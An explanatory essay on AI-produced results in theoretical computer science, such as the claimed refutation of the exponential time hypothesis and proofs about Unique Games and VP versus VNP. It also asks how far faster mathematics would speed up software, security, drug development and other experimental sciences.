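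Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 showed new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and a series of solutions to open mathematical problems came at a score of about 0.76, Inc. Russia reported. Pachocki expects another wave of abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

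If abilities appear at thresholds like these, a sudden run of theorems is weak evidence that research has sped up. Perplexity could keep falling at the same steady rate, and the theorems would still arrive in a burst once it crossed a threshold.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity also has weaknesses as a measure. Companies train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Training a model to reason step by step can also make it much more capable without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity alone while its models became much better at AI research.

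## Would answering every well-posed question solve computer science?

Even if AI never speeds up its own research, it might learn to answer every question in computer science that someone has stated precisely enough to have a right answer. That would finish much of the field's theory, where researchers mostly ask such questions. But programmers also have to find out what their customers want, security engineers depend on some problems staying unsolved, and designers have to watch people use what they make.

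### Switches and conditions

The theoretical result that has most unsettled researchers concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You have n switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Each condition mentions at most three switches, and the puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies the whole list. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fixed fraction of n. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that this fraction can't be made arbitrarily small, meaning that for some ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every case in 2^(εn) steps.

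On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm whose running time is 2 to the power of a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The factor after n approaches zero as n grows, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(εn) for any positive ε. But it shrinks so slowly that the exponent stays above n^0.99 for all large n. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both companies' models reached their proofs on the same day, 16 October, and Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

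Most of that work can survive with small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, which rules out only running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)), where L is the length of the list of conditions. The new algorithms don't contradict this conjecture. For many problems, theorists had used ETH to show that no algorithm could do much better than 2^√n. Under the older conjecture, they can still rule out 2^(n^0.49). At n = 10,000, the exponent falls from 100 to about 91.

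The older conjecture can't support finer distinctions between running times. Brunner and colleagues give the example of a k × k grid of points in which some pairs are linked. The task is to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to one another. ETH implied that this takes roughly 2^(k log k) steps, while the older conjecture doesn't rule out 2^k.

The algorithms don't speed up every hard problem, either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) looks at problems whose solution has to form a single connected network. The natural translation of such a problem into 3-SAT needs about n log n true-or-false variables instead of n. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time is larger than n, so the advantage disappears.

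The checking is well advanced but unfinished. Both companies released Lean versions. OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended result, but did not judge the proof. Ryan Williams and Russell Impagliazzo are helping to organise an independent review, which is still under way. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that taking part in their public discussion doesn't mean certifying the proof, and that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass offered another argument against ETH on 25 November. Meanwhile, Brunner and colleagues call the hypothesis false, whereas *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* says only that the two preprints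 "claim to refute" it.

### Faster on paper

Nobody will solve a real 3-SAT problem with these algorithms. Even if the hidden constant were 1, a problem with n = 1,000 would take about 2^1050 steps, which is worse than trying all 2^1000 settings. The real constants are far larger. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that one version of its algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables (switches) or clauses (conditions), while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

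*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* estimates how large a formula must be before the algorithm counts its solutions faster than the best known method. For formulas with as many conditions as switches, a series of refinements worked out with Claude lowered that size from about 2^33858 conditions to about 2^420, which is still far out of reach. For 3-SAT in general, the preprint argues that no algorithm built on the same pattern could be faster below about 2^6000 switches, however well someone tuned it, so a usable method would need a different idea.

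An algorithm with a much better running time might still be useless. Suppose someone found one that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, with no hidden constant. At n = 1,000, log₂ n is about 10, so the algorithm would take about 2^100 steps, which theorists would regard as an enormous advance on 2^1000. But a computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would still need roughly 40,000 years, so an airline with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions to make would keep using its existing software.

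### Labels, coin flips and polynomials

OpenAI's October release also contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which each point gets one of R labels. Each link has a rule that pairs the labels at its two ends, so choosing one determines the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, you can find one easily by guessing the label of one point in each connected part and following the links, which takes at most R guesses per part.

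The conjecture concerns networks in which not all the rules can hold at once. It states that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell a network in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

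This puzzle matters because many other results depend on it. In the Max-Cut problem, for example, you split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links. Khot and others showed that if the conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee more, unless every NP problem can be solved efficiently. Researchers were still building on the conjecture when OpenAI made its claim. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) uses it as the starting point for a new hardness proof. A proof of the conjecture would therefore answer many practical-sounding questions at once, mostly by showing that it isn't worth looking for a better guarantee.

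Another claim in the release, L = BPL, is about memory. L contains the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is about enough to remember a few positions in the input. BPL also allows coin flips and a small chance of error. For instance, you can find out whether two points in a network are connected by wandering at random from one of them for long enough. In a network with a million points, remembering where you are takes only 20 bits. In 2005, Omer Reingold found a way to do this task without coin flips. The new claim is that you can always do without them, using at most a constant factor more memory.

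Neither proof had been peer reviewed when *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the release's 372 groups of results in October. Xie lists the Unique Games proof as formalised in Lean but didn't run the code, and OpenAI's own catalogue gave the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked". Both claims have therefore had much less scrutiny than the ETH result, which several independent groups have since examined.

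A third claim, VP ≠ VNP, came on 23 November, again from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. The determinant of a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of products with one entry from each row and column, but only the determinant gives some products a minus sign. For a 30 × 30 grid, each sum has about 2.7 × 10^32 products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in about 9,000 multiplications. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known methods take tens of billions of steps.

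VP is roughly the class of polynomials that have such shortcuts, and the permanent is among the hardest members of the larger class VNP. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) records that researchers had already ruled out small circuits with a fixed number of layers for the permanent. The new claim extends this to small circuits with any number of layers. Both companies released Lean proofs of the separation, though Eurasia Review cautions that these don't necessarily cover every numerical bound in the papers.

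VP ≠ VNP is often described as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Proving VP ≠ VNP wouldn't settle whether P ≠ NP, because finding out whether one cheap delivery route exists doesn't require adding up an expression that covers every possible route.

### An answer to a question nobody asked

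The most surprising result may be one that OpenAI didn't announce. Its paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication needed a lower bound for another task, checking whether a list contains repeated items. Fakti.bg reported that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams noticed while reading the paper that this bound would itself be a breakthrough.

The bound is about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple components called gates. A counting argument shows that almost every function of n bits needs exponentially many gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but it doesn't identify a specific function that does. For specific functions that people can describe, researchers had proved only that about 3.1n gates were necessary, and a recent preprint claims 3.5n, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026).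 OpenAI's proof would raise this lower bound to n(log n)^a gates for some positive a, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n.

The new bound may overtake 3.1n only for extremely long lists. If a were 0.1, the list would need more than about 2^82,000 items. The result matters because nobody had proved a bound that grows faster than a fixed multiple of n in half a century, and a first step of this kind may lead to larger ones.

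This claim has been checked the least. OpenAI's Lean work covers part of the matrix result and doesn't list the circuit bound separately. A preprint of 4 December sets out the bound on its own, but reviewers haven't assessed it. Zamir told reporters it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed what the proof contained.

That episode counts against the idea that answers on request would finish even the theory of computing. A mathematician has to know that an answer matters before requesting it or recognising it. But AI could also read long proofs for useful by-products. Xie used AI to look for reusable lemmas in the October release and found one that extended a lower bound from circuits with three layers to circuits with any fixed number of layers.

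The largest question in the subject, whether P equals NP, remains open. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by people, machines or both. One of his reasons was the "huge chasm" between the Erdős problems AI had solved and the Millennium problems. The Riemann proof has since weakened that reason, although an expert guided it. Aaronson writes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that he thinks 2026 is clearly the last year of theoretical computer science in its familiar style.

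### Questions without a method

Some well-posed questions are beyond any computer. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no program can solve it. Suppose a program H always predicted correctly. You could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

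The argument rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it stops. It doesn't prevent anyone from showing that a particular program stops, and engineers routinely avoid the problem by using checkers that sometimes report "don't know" or languages in which every program stops. For most commercial software, the halting problem therefore makes tools somewhat harder to design but doesn't hinder their users.

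A few questions have answers that the standard axioms of mathematics can't establish. One is the busy beaver problem, about how long simple machines can run, once the machines have enough rules. Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed in 2016 that the axioms can't settle the value for 8,000 rules. Aaronson (2026) reports that a series of improvements made with the help of AI had lowered the number of rules to 230 by October 2026. The value for 230 rules is a definite whole number, but nobody can prove which one without assuming something beyond those axioms. "Every answerable question" has to exclude these cases, and more will probably turn up.

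Lower bounds rule out less than they seem to. Ten items can be in 3,628,800 different orders, and no comparison between two items is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, so no method based on comparisons can always sort them with fewer than 22 comparisons. But if you know the items are whole numbers from 1 to 100, you can put each into one of 100 numbered boxes and read them out in order, without comparing any two. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this method, which uses the numbers' known range.

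### How much do complexity limits restrain AI?

Some writers have argued that limits like these would keep AI from becoming much more capable than people. Ramez Naam gave an example in which designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. If the human designers have an intelligence of 1, an AI with an intelligence of 2 could do twice as much work as they could, but that would only be enough to design a mind with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.4. The AI's successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI.

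In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern thinks each step of the general argument is doubtful or false. The steps are that the tasks that matter belong to hard classes such as NP, that hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes, that the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than others, and that slightly larger cases bring only slightly larger rewards. Hardness theorems usually apply to finding an exact answer in the worst case with a fully general method. In practice, people can accept a small chance of error, settle for a nearly perfect answer, or change the problem, as a warehouse owner can by painting lines on the floor for robots that navigate badly.

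Route planning supports his view. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most 69 units, or less than 0.01%, longer than the shortest possible. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, but the route could have been used fourteen months earlier, when Helsgaun found it. Gwern cites a route through 1.9 million cities that is known to be within 0.05% of the shortest.

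His suggestion that a powerful agent can always use more computing power is less convincing for the hardest problems. If a method takes n² steps, a computer a million times as fast can handle inputs 1,000 times as large in the same time. If it takes 2^n steps, the same computer can handle only 20 more switches. Approximation doesn't help with every problem either. It works well for planning routes, since one 0.05% longer than the best is still excellent, but an encryption key with 0.05% of its digits wrong usually can't decrypt anything. Cryptographers also choose problems that are hard in nearly every case, so that an attacker can't count on getting an easy one.

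Gwern's argument therefore applies well to planning, design and most of engineering, where a good answer is enough, but poorly where someone has deliberately made the problem hard or needs a guarantee that covers every case.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on how hard NP problems are. He illustrated them with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss by giving him a problem he can't solve but whose answer the class can check.

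| World | How hard are NP problems? | Can the teacher embarrass Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | All are easy. | No. Gauss solves anything whose answer the class can check. |
| Heuristica | Some are hard, but those are hard to find. | Only by spending about as long looking for a problem as Gauss spends solving it. |
| Pessiland | Hard ones are easy to produce, but not together with their answers. | Yes, but the teacher can't solve the problem either. |
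| Minicrypt | Hard ones are easy to produce together with their answers. | Yes, and the teacher can then reveal the answer. |
| Cryptomania | As in Minicrypt, and strangers can also agree on a secret in public. | Yes, and the teacher can tell another pupil the answer in front of Gauss without his understanding it. |

An efficient algorithm for NP problems would put us in Algorithmica, the nearest theoretical counterpart to a functionally solved computer science. You could describe what makes a timetable, circuit or delivery plan good and get the best one. You could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, or the smallest program that fits a set of data. You would also lose nearly all cryptography, because an attacker can check whether a key is right and so could use the algorithm to find it. All of this requires an algorithm that is efficient in practice. One that takes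 n^100 steps counts as efficient in theory, but it would need 10^300 steps at n = 1,000.

Refuting ETH wouldn't show which of the five worlds we live in. ETH is about the hardest cases of 3-SAT, and an algorithm slightly faster than exponential is compatible with all five. Most cryptographers assume we live in Cryptomania, since people do exchange secrets with strangers over the internet. Fortnow thinks AI and other advances have already taken us to "Optiland", where we get most of the benefits of P = NP and codes stay unbroken. If he's right, engineers can get much of what Algorithmica offers without any new theorem, and the benefits they'd still lack matter less to them than the fame of the P versus NP question suggests.

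### From proofs to programs

Software looks like the next part of the field to be solved, because proofs and programs are closely related. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a precise statement matches a type, which describes what a program takes in and gives back, and a proof of the statement matches a program of that type. For example, a proof that every list has a sorted version is a sorting program if it shows how to build the sorted list. A reply to *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* claims on this basis that a superhuman mathematician would also be a superhuman programmer.

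The correspondence between proofs and programs applies most directly to constructive proofs, which show how to find something rather than only that it exists, and to a style of programming that resembles mathematics. A correct proof may also give a program that is too slow to be useful. For example, one proof of the sorting statement tries every possible order of the items, which means up to 2.4 × 10^18 orders for 20 items. To get a useful program, the statement has to specify how fast the program must run.

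You also have to specify what you actually want. If you require only that a sorting program's output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes that. It's harder to specify a program that handles refunds for a shop, because the owner may never have decided what happens when a customer returns half of a discounted pair. An AI can ask good questions and propose a rule, but the owner has to choose one, and may find out what they wanted only after seeing the program refuse someone a refund.

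Porting software avoids most of this difficulty, because the existing program already shows what the new one should do, and a programmer can run both on the same input and compare the results. With AI writing the code, porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, took 11 days and produced 535,496 lines. This is strong evidence that code matching a known standard is becoming quick to write, even for very large programs. It is little evidence of how fast anyone could have designed Bun in the first place.

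Broader data suggest that much of the work of producing software isn't writing code. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of the extra code may have improved quality, which a count of releases doesn't measure. But if a lack of code had been the main constraint, you'd expect releases and downloads to have risen much more.

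Cheap proofs could still make new kinds of work possible. In another reply to Hilton's post, a commenter suggested that some industries test prototypes only because hiring a mathematician for ten years costs more. If an exact description were enough to get an answer, a company that now spends six months and $50,000 on each prototype might go through dozens a day for about $1,000. The commenter couldn't name such an industry, though someone else gave the example of protein design, which AI predictions of protein structure have sped up. Software that controls aircraft or medical devices seems a good candidate, because its makers already write detailed specifications and face serious consequences for mistakes.

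### When an answer removes a protection

Security differs from the rest of the field because people rely on some problems staying hard. When you send a card number to a shop, encryption keeps it secret only as long as nobody can quickly solve a particular mathematical problem. An AI that answered every question on request would also solve that problem for an attacker.

The refutation of ETH doesn't break any encryption in use. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview republished by The Standard, that the result is not a security threat, but that later extensions might call for stronger encryption. Suppose a designer wants any attack to take at least 2^128 steps. If the best attack takes 2^n steps, a problem of size n = 128 is enough. If an attack takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, n must be about 1,330. Keys would then be about ten times as long, a large but manageable increase. If an attack took only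 n³ steps, no practical size would be safe.

Post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, is the most exposed because so much new infrastructure will depend on it. Many of its schemes rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In August 2026 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein discussed a claimed quantum algorithm, by Simon, for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely tied to lattices. Bernstein (2026) pointed to what looked like a computer-checked proof, by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, that the computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9). An efficient attack would need far less, so the proof removes the immediate worry. It also shows how AI's strengths in formal proof could help defenders dismiss false alarms quickly. But the bound applies only to this algorithm,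 so a better one could still exist.

The late 2026 findings on post-quantum cryptography imply that institutions can't install the new schemes once and then rely on them indefinitely. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, and doing so would require proving that P ≠ NP. Without such a proof, a single good idea could break the schemes and make both new messages and those recorded years earlier readable. Defenders would then need to switch schemes quickly, which depends on how fast banks, governments and device makers can update equipment that may be decades old.

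Mathematics also protects computer systems less than people tend to assume. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency gets information without breaking ciphers, such as tampering with computers in the post, tapping private cables and obtaining keys by court order. He concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring numbers is often among the least important influences on a system's security. AI could close many of the remaining security holes in software by proving that programs meet their specifications, and Hilton expected superhuman mathematics to favour defence more than the average technology does.

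### Questions for users and machines

In other parts of computer science, the best answer depends on facts that no one can deduce. For example, when a computer's limited fast memory fills up, something has to be discarded to make room for new data. In 1966, László Bélády gave the best possible rule, which is to discard whatever the computer will need again furthest in the future. Engineers still work on the problem because they don't know what people will ask for next. They study records of real use, guess at the pattern and measure how well each guess does. A rule that works well for a video service may work poorly for a bank.

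Machine learning belongs here as well, since researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new method improves it.

Interface design depends even more on observation. Suppose a shop wants to test whether a new payment page raises the share of visitors who complete an order from 5% to 5.5%. It has to show each version to about 31,000 people, by the standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. That takes more than two weeks at 4,000 visitors a day, however intelligent the designer is. An AI could predict how people will react and discard the worst ideas before the test. The shop would still have to check those predictions against what real visitors do from time to time, particularly after customers had got used to the old page or to AI assistants that shop for them.

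The shop also has to decide whether more completed orders is what it wants. A page that hides the delivery charge until the last step might win the test and produce more complaints a month later. The shop could add complaints to the measure, then returns, then whether customers come back next year, but each addition makes the test slower, and the last would make it take at least a year.

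## Would faster mathematics speed up sciences that need experiments?

A shop testing a payment page must wait for customers to use it, just as a biologist must wait for cells to grow. If this kind of waiting determines how fast most sciences progress, AI could transform mathematics and much of computer science while speeding up the rest of science only a little.

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton predicted that an AI able to settle ten-year problems within hours would "completely upend" the formal sciences, in which he included theoretical physics. He thought the applied sciences would speed up noticeably but perhaps not dramatically, because a missing proof seldom holds them back.

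Hilton thought the practical effects might be largest in cryptography, programming languages and formal verification (proving that a program or chip meets its specification). He listed experimental physics and computational chemistry next. He also expected a significant speed-up in the more mathematical work on AI alignment, though its philosophical problems might remain. He thought progress in most experimental sciences would depend more on programming, robotics and tasks with no clear right answer than on mathematics.

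Another difference, according to one reply, is that a mathematician can discard a failed proof and try again without consequences, which is true of few activities outside mathematics. A doctor, for example, can't try a million doses on a patient the way an AI can make a million attempts at a theorem.

In L Rudolf L's scenario, scientists use such an AI more widely than Hilton suggests. By 2027, they hand over the mathematical part of almost every project. But if that part takes a tenth of a project's time, then by Amdahl's law, doing it instantly would make the project only about 11% faster.

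### When calculation replaces a prototype

The commenter on Hilton's post who suggested that easily obtained proofs could replace some prototypes doubted that scientists and engineers would keep working as they do now. If stating a problem formally practically amounted to solving it, they might reorganise their work around problems they could state formally. The commenter compared this to the Jevons effect. The 19th-century economist Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal because they found more uses for the engines. Easier mathematics might likewise lead companies to calculate much of what they now learn by building and testing.

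Engineers already do this where they can. When a beam rests on supports at both ends and carries a load in the middle, it sags by

F × L³ / (48 × E × I)

where F is the force of the load, L is the length of the beam, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. A beam twice as long sags eight times as much, and nobody has to build the longer one to find out. But somebody did have to stretch a piece of steel to measure E. The formula also doesn't tell you whether the beam will crack after 30 years of traffic.

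Calculation can replace a prototype only if engineers know the right equations, have measured the inputs and can solve the equations accurately enough. AI mathematics helps mainly with solving them. Another commenter suggested nuclear fusion, because designing a reactor means solving very difficult equations for the plasma, the extremely hot gas inside it. Better mathematics could help a great deal if it produced a faster way to calculate how a particular plasma behaves, but a theorem about the equations in general might not help at all. For instance, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is about whether a fluid's speed can ever become infinite, and it doesn't give an aircraft designer a better estimate of the drag on a wing.

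### Protein shapes and new drugs

Protein structure prediction is a proposed example of this switch to calculation, and AI has already replaced a lot of laboratory work there.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists traditionally found these shapes through experiments, such as firing X-rays at protein crystals. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) attributes major gains in AlphaFold's accuracy to a change in the design of its neural networks. For many proteins, a prediction that takes minutes or hours can now replace an experiment that took months or years.

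AlphaFold is only partly an example of what the commenter had in mind. It learned to predict protein shapes from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, rather than deducing them from the laws of physics. It did much better than the careful physical models of folding that researchers had also spent decades building. A superhuman mathematician without the laboratory data might not have been able to do the same.

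Knowing a protein's shape also completes only part of the work of developing a drug. A typical project goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose a protein that they think contributes to a disease.
2. They find out its shape.
3. They design a molecule that should attach to the protein and change what it does.
4. They make the molecule and test it on cells and then on animals.
5. Doctors test it on people, first for safety and then for whether it works.

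AlphaFold made the second step much faster and helps with the third. It doesn't show whether blocking the protein would cure the disease or whether the drug would damage the liver. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that cell experiments can take days or weeks, animal experiments months and human trials years.

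Suppose the second and third steps take three years of an 11-year project. An AI that did both instantly would cut the project to eight years, making it about 1.4 times as fast. The reply about proteins gave much more impressive figures, but they were copied from the comment about prototypes, so they aren't measurements.

Better predictions can still increase the number of new drugs without shortening any trial. If one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials works, and better predictions raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials produces twice as many useful drugs. To do this, an AI would have to predict what a drug does in a whole body, which is much harder than predicting the shape of one protein.

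### Returns to intelligence

Amodei suggests thinking about these delays in terms of what economists call "marginal returns", the extra output you get from a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Applied to intelligence, the question is how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. Amodei lists five things that can limit progress when intelligence is plentiful.

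| Limit | Amodei's example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace. | Find laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. | Build a larger particle accelerator. |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three bodies orbiting one another far into the future. | Little can be done in general. |
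| Human constraints | Clinical trials have to meet legal requirements. | Improve the way trials work. |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light. | None |

More intelligence sometimes helps little, as with the orbits, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system and a better theorem doesn't make the measurements more precise. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

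Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, producing 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in the field. They include gene editing with CRISPR, better microscopes and cheaper ways to read DNA. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lucky experiments. Some also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

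These arguments are reasonable but not conclusive. Scientists who have made one major discovery find it easier to get money, equipment and talented students, so repeated success doesn't depend on skill alone. CRISPR was clearly worth pursuing in hindsight, but a researcher in 1990 would have had to pick it out from thousands of other curiosities, most of which led nowhere.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of biology into one year, because many experiments have to follow one another, as they do in AI research. He is more optimistic about human trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. By the standard calculation, if a drug raises five-year survival from 50% to 55%, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug raises survival to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough. Doctors could recruit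 the smaller groups much sooner, but would still have to wait up to five years to see who survived, unless they found an earlier sign that the drug was working. The wait was shorter for mRNA Covid vaccines, because infections showed up within months. Regulators approved these vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough.

Hilton and Amodei disagree less than their forecasts suggest, because they have different AI systems in mind. Hilton described an AI that is superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most office jobs. Amodei assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct experiments and control laboratory equipment. None of the biological discoveries he lists is a theorem. His forecast is therefore a reason to expect rapid progress from AI that can do nearly everything biologists do, but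 it is weak evidence about AI that mainly proves theorems.

### Systems without shortcuts

Some systems may be hard to predict even when scientists know their rules exactly. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the computer scientist and physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that AI will never solve all of science because of "computational irreducibility", which means that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to work through every step.

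His best-known example is a pattern called rule 30. You start with a row of white squares with a single black one in the middle. To colour each square in the next row, you look at the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours:

- If the left neighbour is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black.
- If the left neighbour is black, the new square is black only when both of the others are white.

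The first five rows of the growing pattern, with 1 for black and 0 for white, are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The left edge is easy to predict, because you can prove from the rule that every row after the first begins with two black squares. The middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks random. To find its millionth entry by following the rule, you have to colour up to about a trillion squares.

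Wolfram calls predictable parts like the left edge "pockets of reducibility" and thinks AI could help find them. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a pattern of this general kind, each 64 squares wide, and had it continue new ones. It was usually right where the pattern was simple, but produced only a rough likeness where the pattern was complicated.

The network was small, with about 800,000 adjustable numbers, so the experiment doesn't show what a much larger one could learn. The experiment also tested whether the network could guess the outcome without following the rule. An AI that wrote a short program to apply the rule would get every square right, and a pattern 64 squares wide and 64 rows long would take only 4,096 small steps.

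Irreducibility is therefore a weaker limit on useful prediction than it sounds. Even if you can't skip any steps, a computer may carry them out much faster than nature does. Astronomers can simulate centuries of planetary motion in seconds. People also rarely need every detail. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a gas cylinder without tracking individual molecules.

A standard simulation of protein folding advances in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes about 500 billion steps. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating these steps. Nobody could have known in advance that such a good shortcut existed, and nobody knows whether one exists for predicting a drug's effects on a whole body.

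Wolfram's argument also rests on a general principle he proposes, not on a proof for each system. Showing that a particular pattern has no shortcut would require a lower bound, and AI might prove some of those. With such a proof, scientists would at least know when to stop looking for a formula and run the simulation.

### From theorem to patent

The history of inventions gives another way to judge how quickly mathematics affects the rest of the world. A 2017 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations between patents and research papers. A paper that a patent cites is one step from an invention. If that paper cites an earlier one that no patent cites, the earlier paper is two steps away, and so on.

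Kellogg Insight reported that 80% of papers with at least one citation were linked to a later patent through such a chain. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that 61% of patents linked back to a research paper. The connected papers were typically two to four steps away from a patent. Mathematics papers tended to be further away than computer science papers, which fits Hilton's view that mathematics usually affects industry through other fields.

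A faster proof helps less when many more steps separate the theorem from a product. If a theorem takes five years to prove and four further pieces of research take five years each, one after another, an AI that proves the theorem in an afternoon only shortens the wait for a product from 25 years to 20. The wait shrinks much more if AI can also do some of the later work, as it might when the next two steps are an algorithm and a program.

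Citations are a crude measure of influence, however. They miss mathematics that has become too familiar to cite, such as the calculus in almost every engineering design. They also miss inventions without patents, including a lot of software that companies keep secret or give away. Citations can also exaggerate the influence of research, because a patent may cite a paper that its inventor never used. A chain of four citations can even connect a theorem to a product that has nothing to do with it, if each paper cites the previous one for a different reason. Counting the steps in a chain also doesn't show how long they took. The polynomial method behind the Muon optimiser was about 90 years old when someone first used it to train a language model.

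### Cars and laboratory robots

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the excitement over the Riemann proof by pointing to what AI still can't do in the physical world. On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk posted that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there were still no "level 5" cars, which can drive without human help in all conditions (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while Musk's companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without any training.

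NDTV (2026) collected several responses to LeCun. One person pointed out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Another wrote that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people, so it doesn't matter whether they meet the definition of level 5. A third thought LeCun sounded like people who had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", an error it later stopped making.

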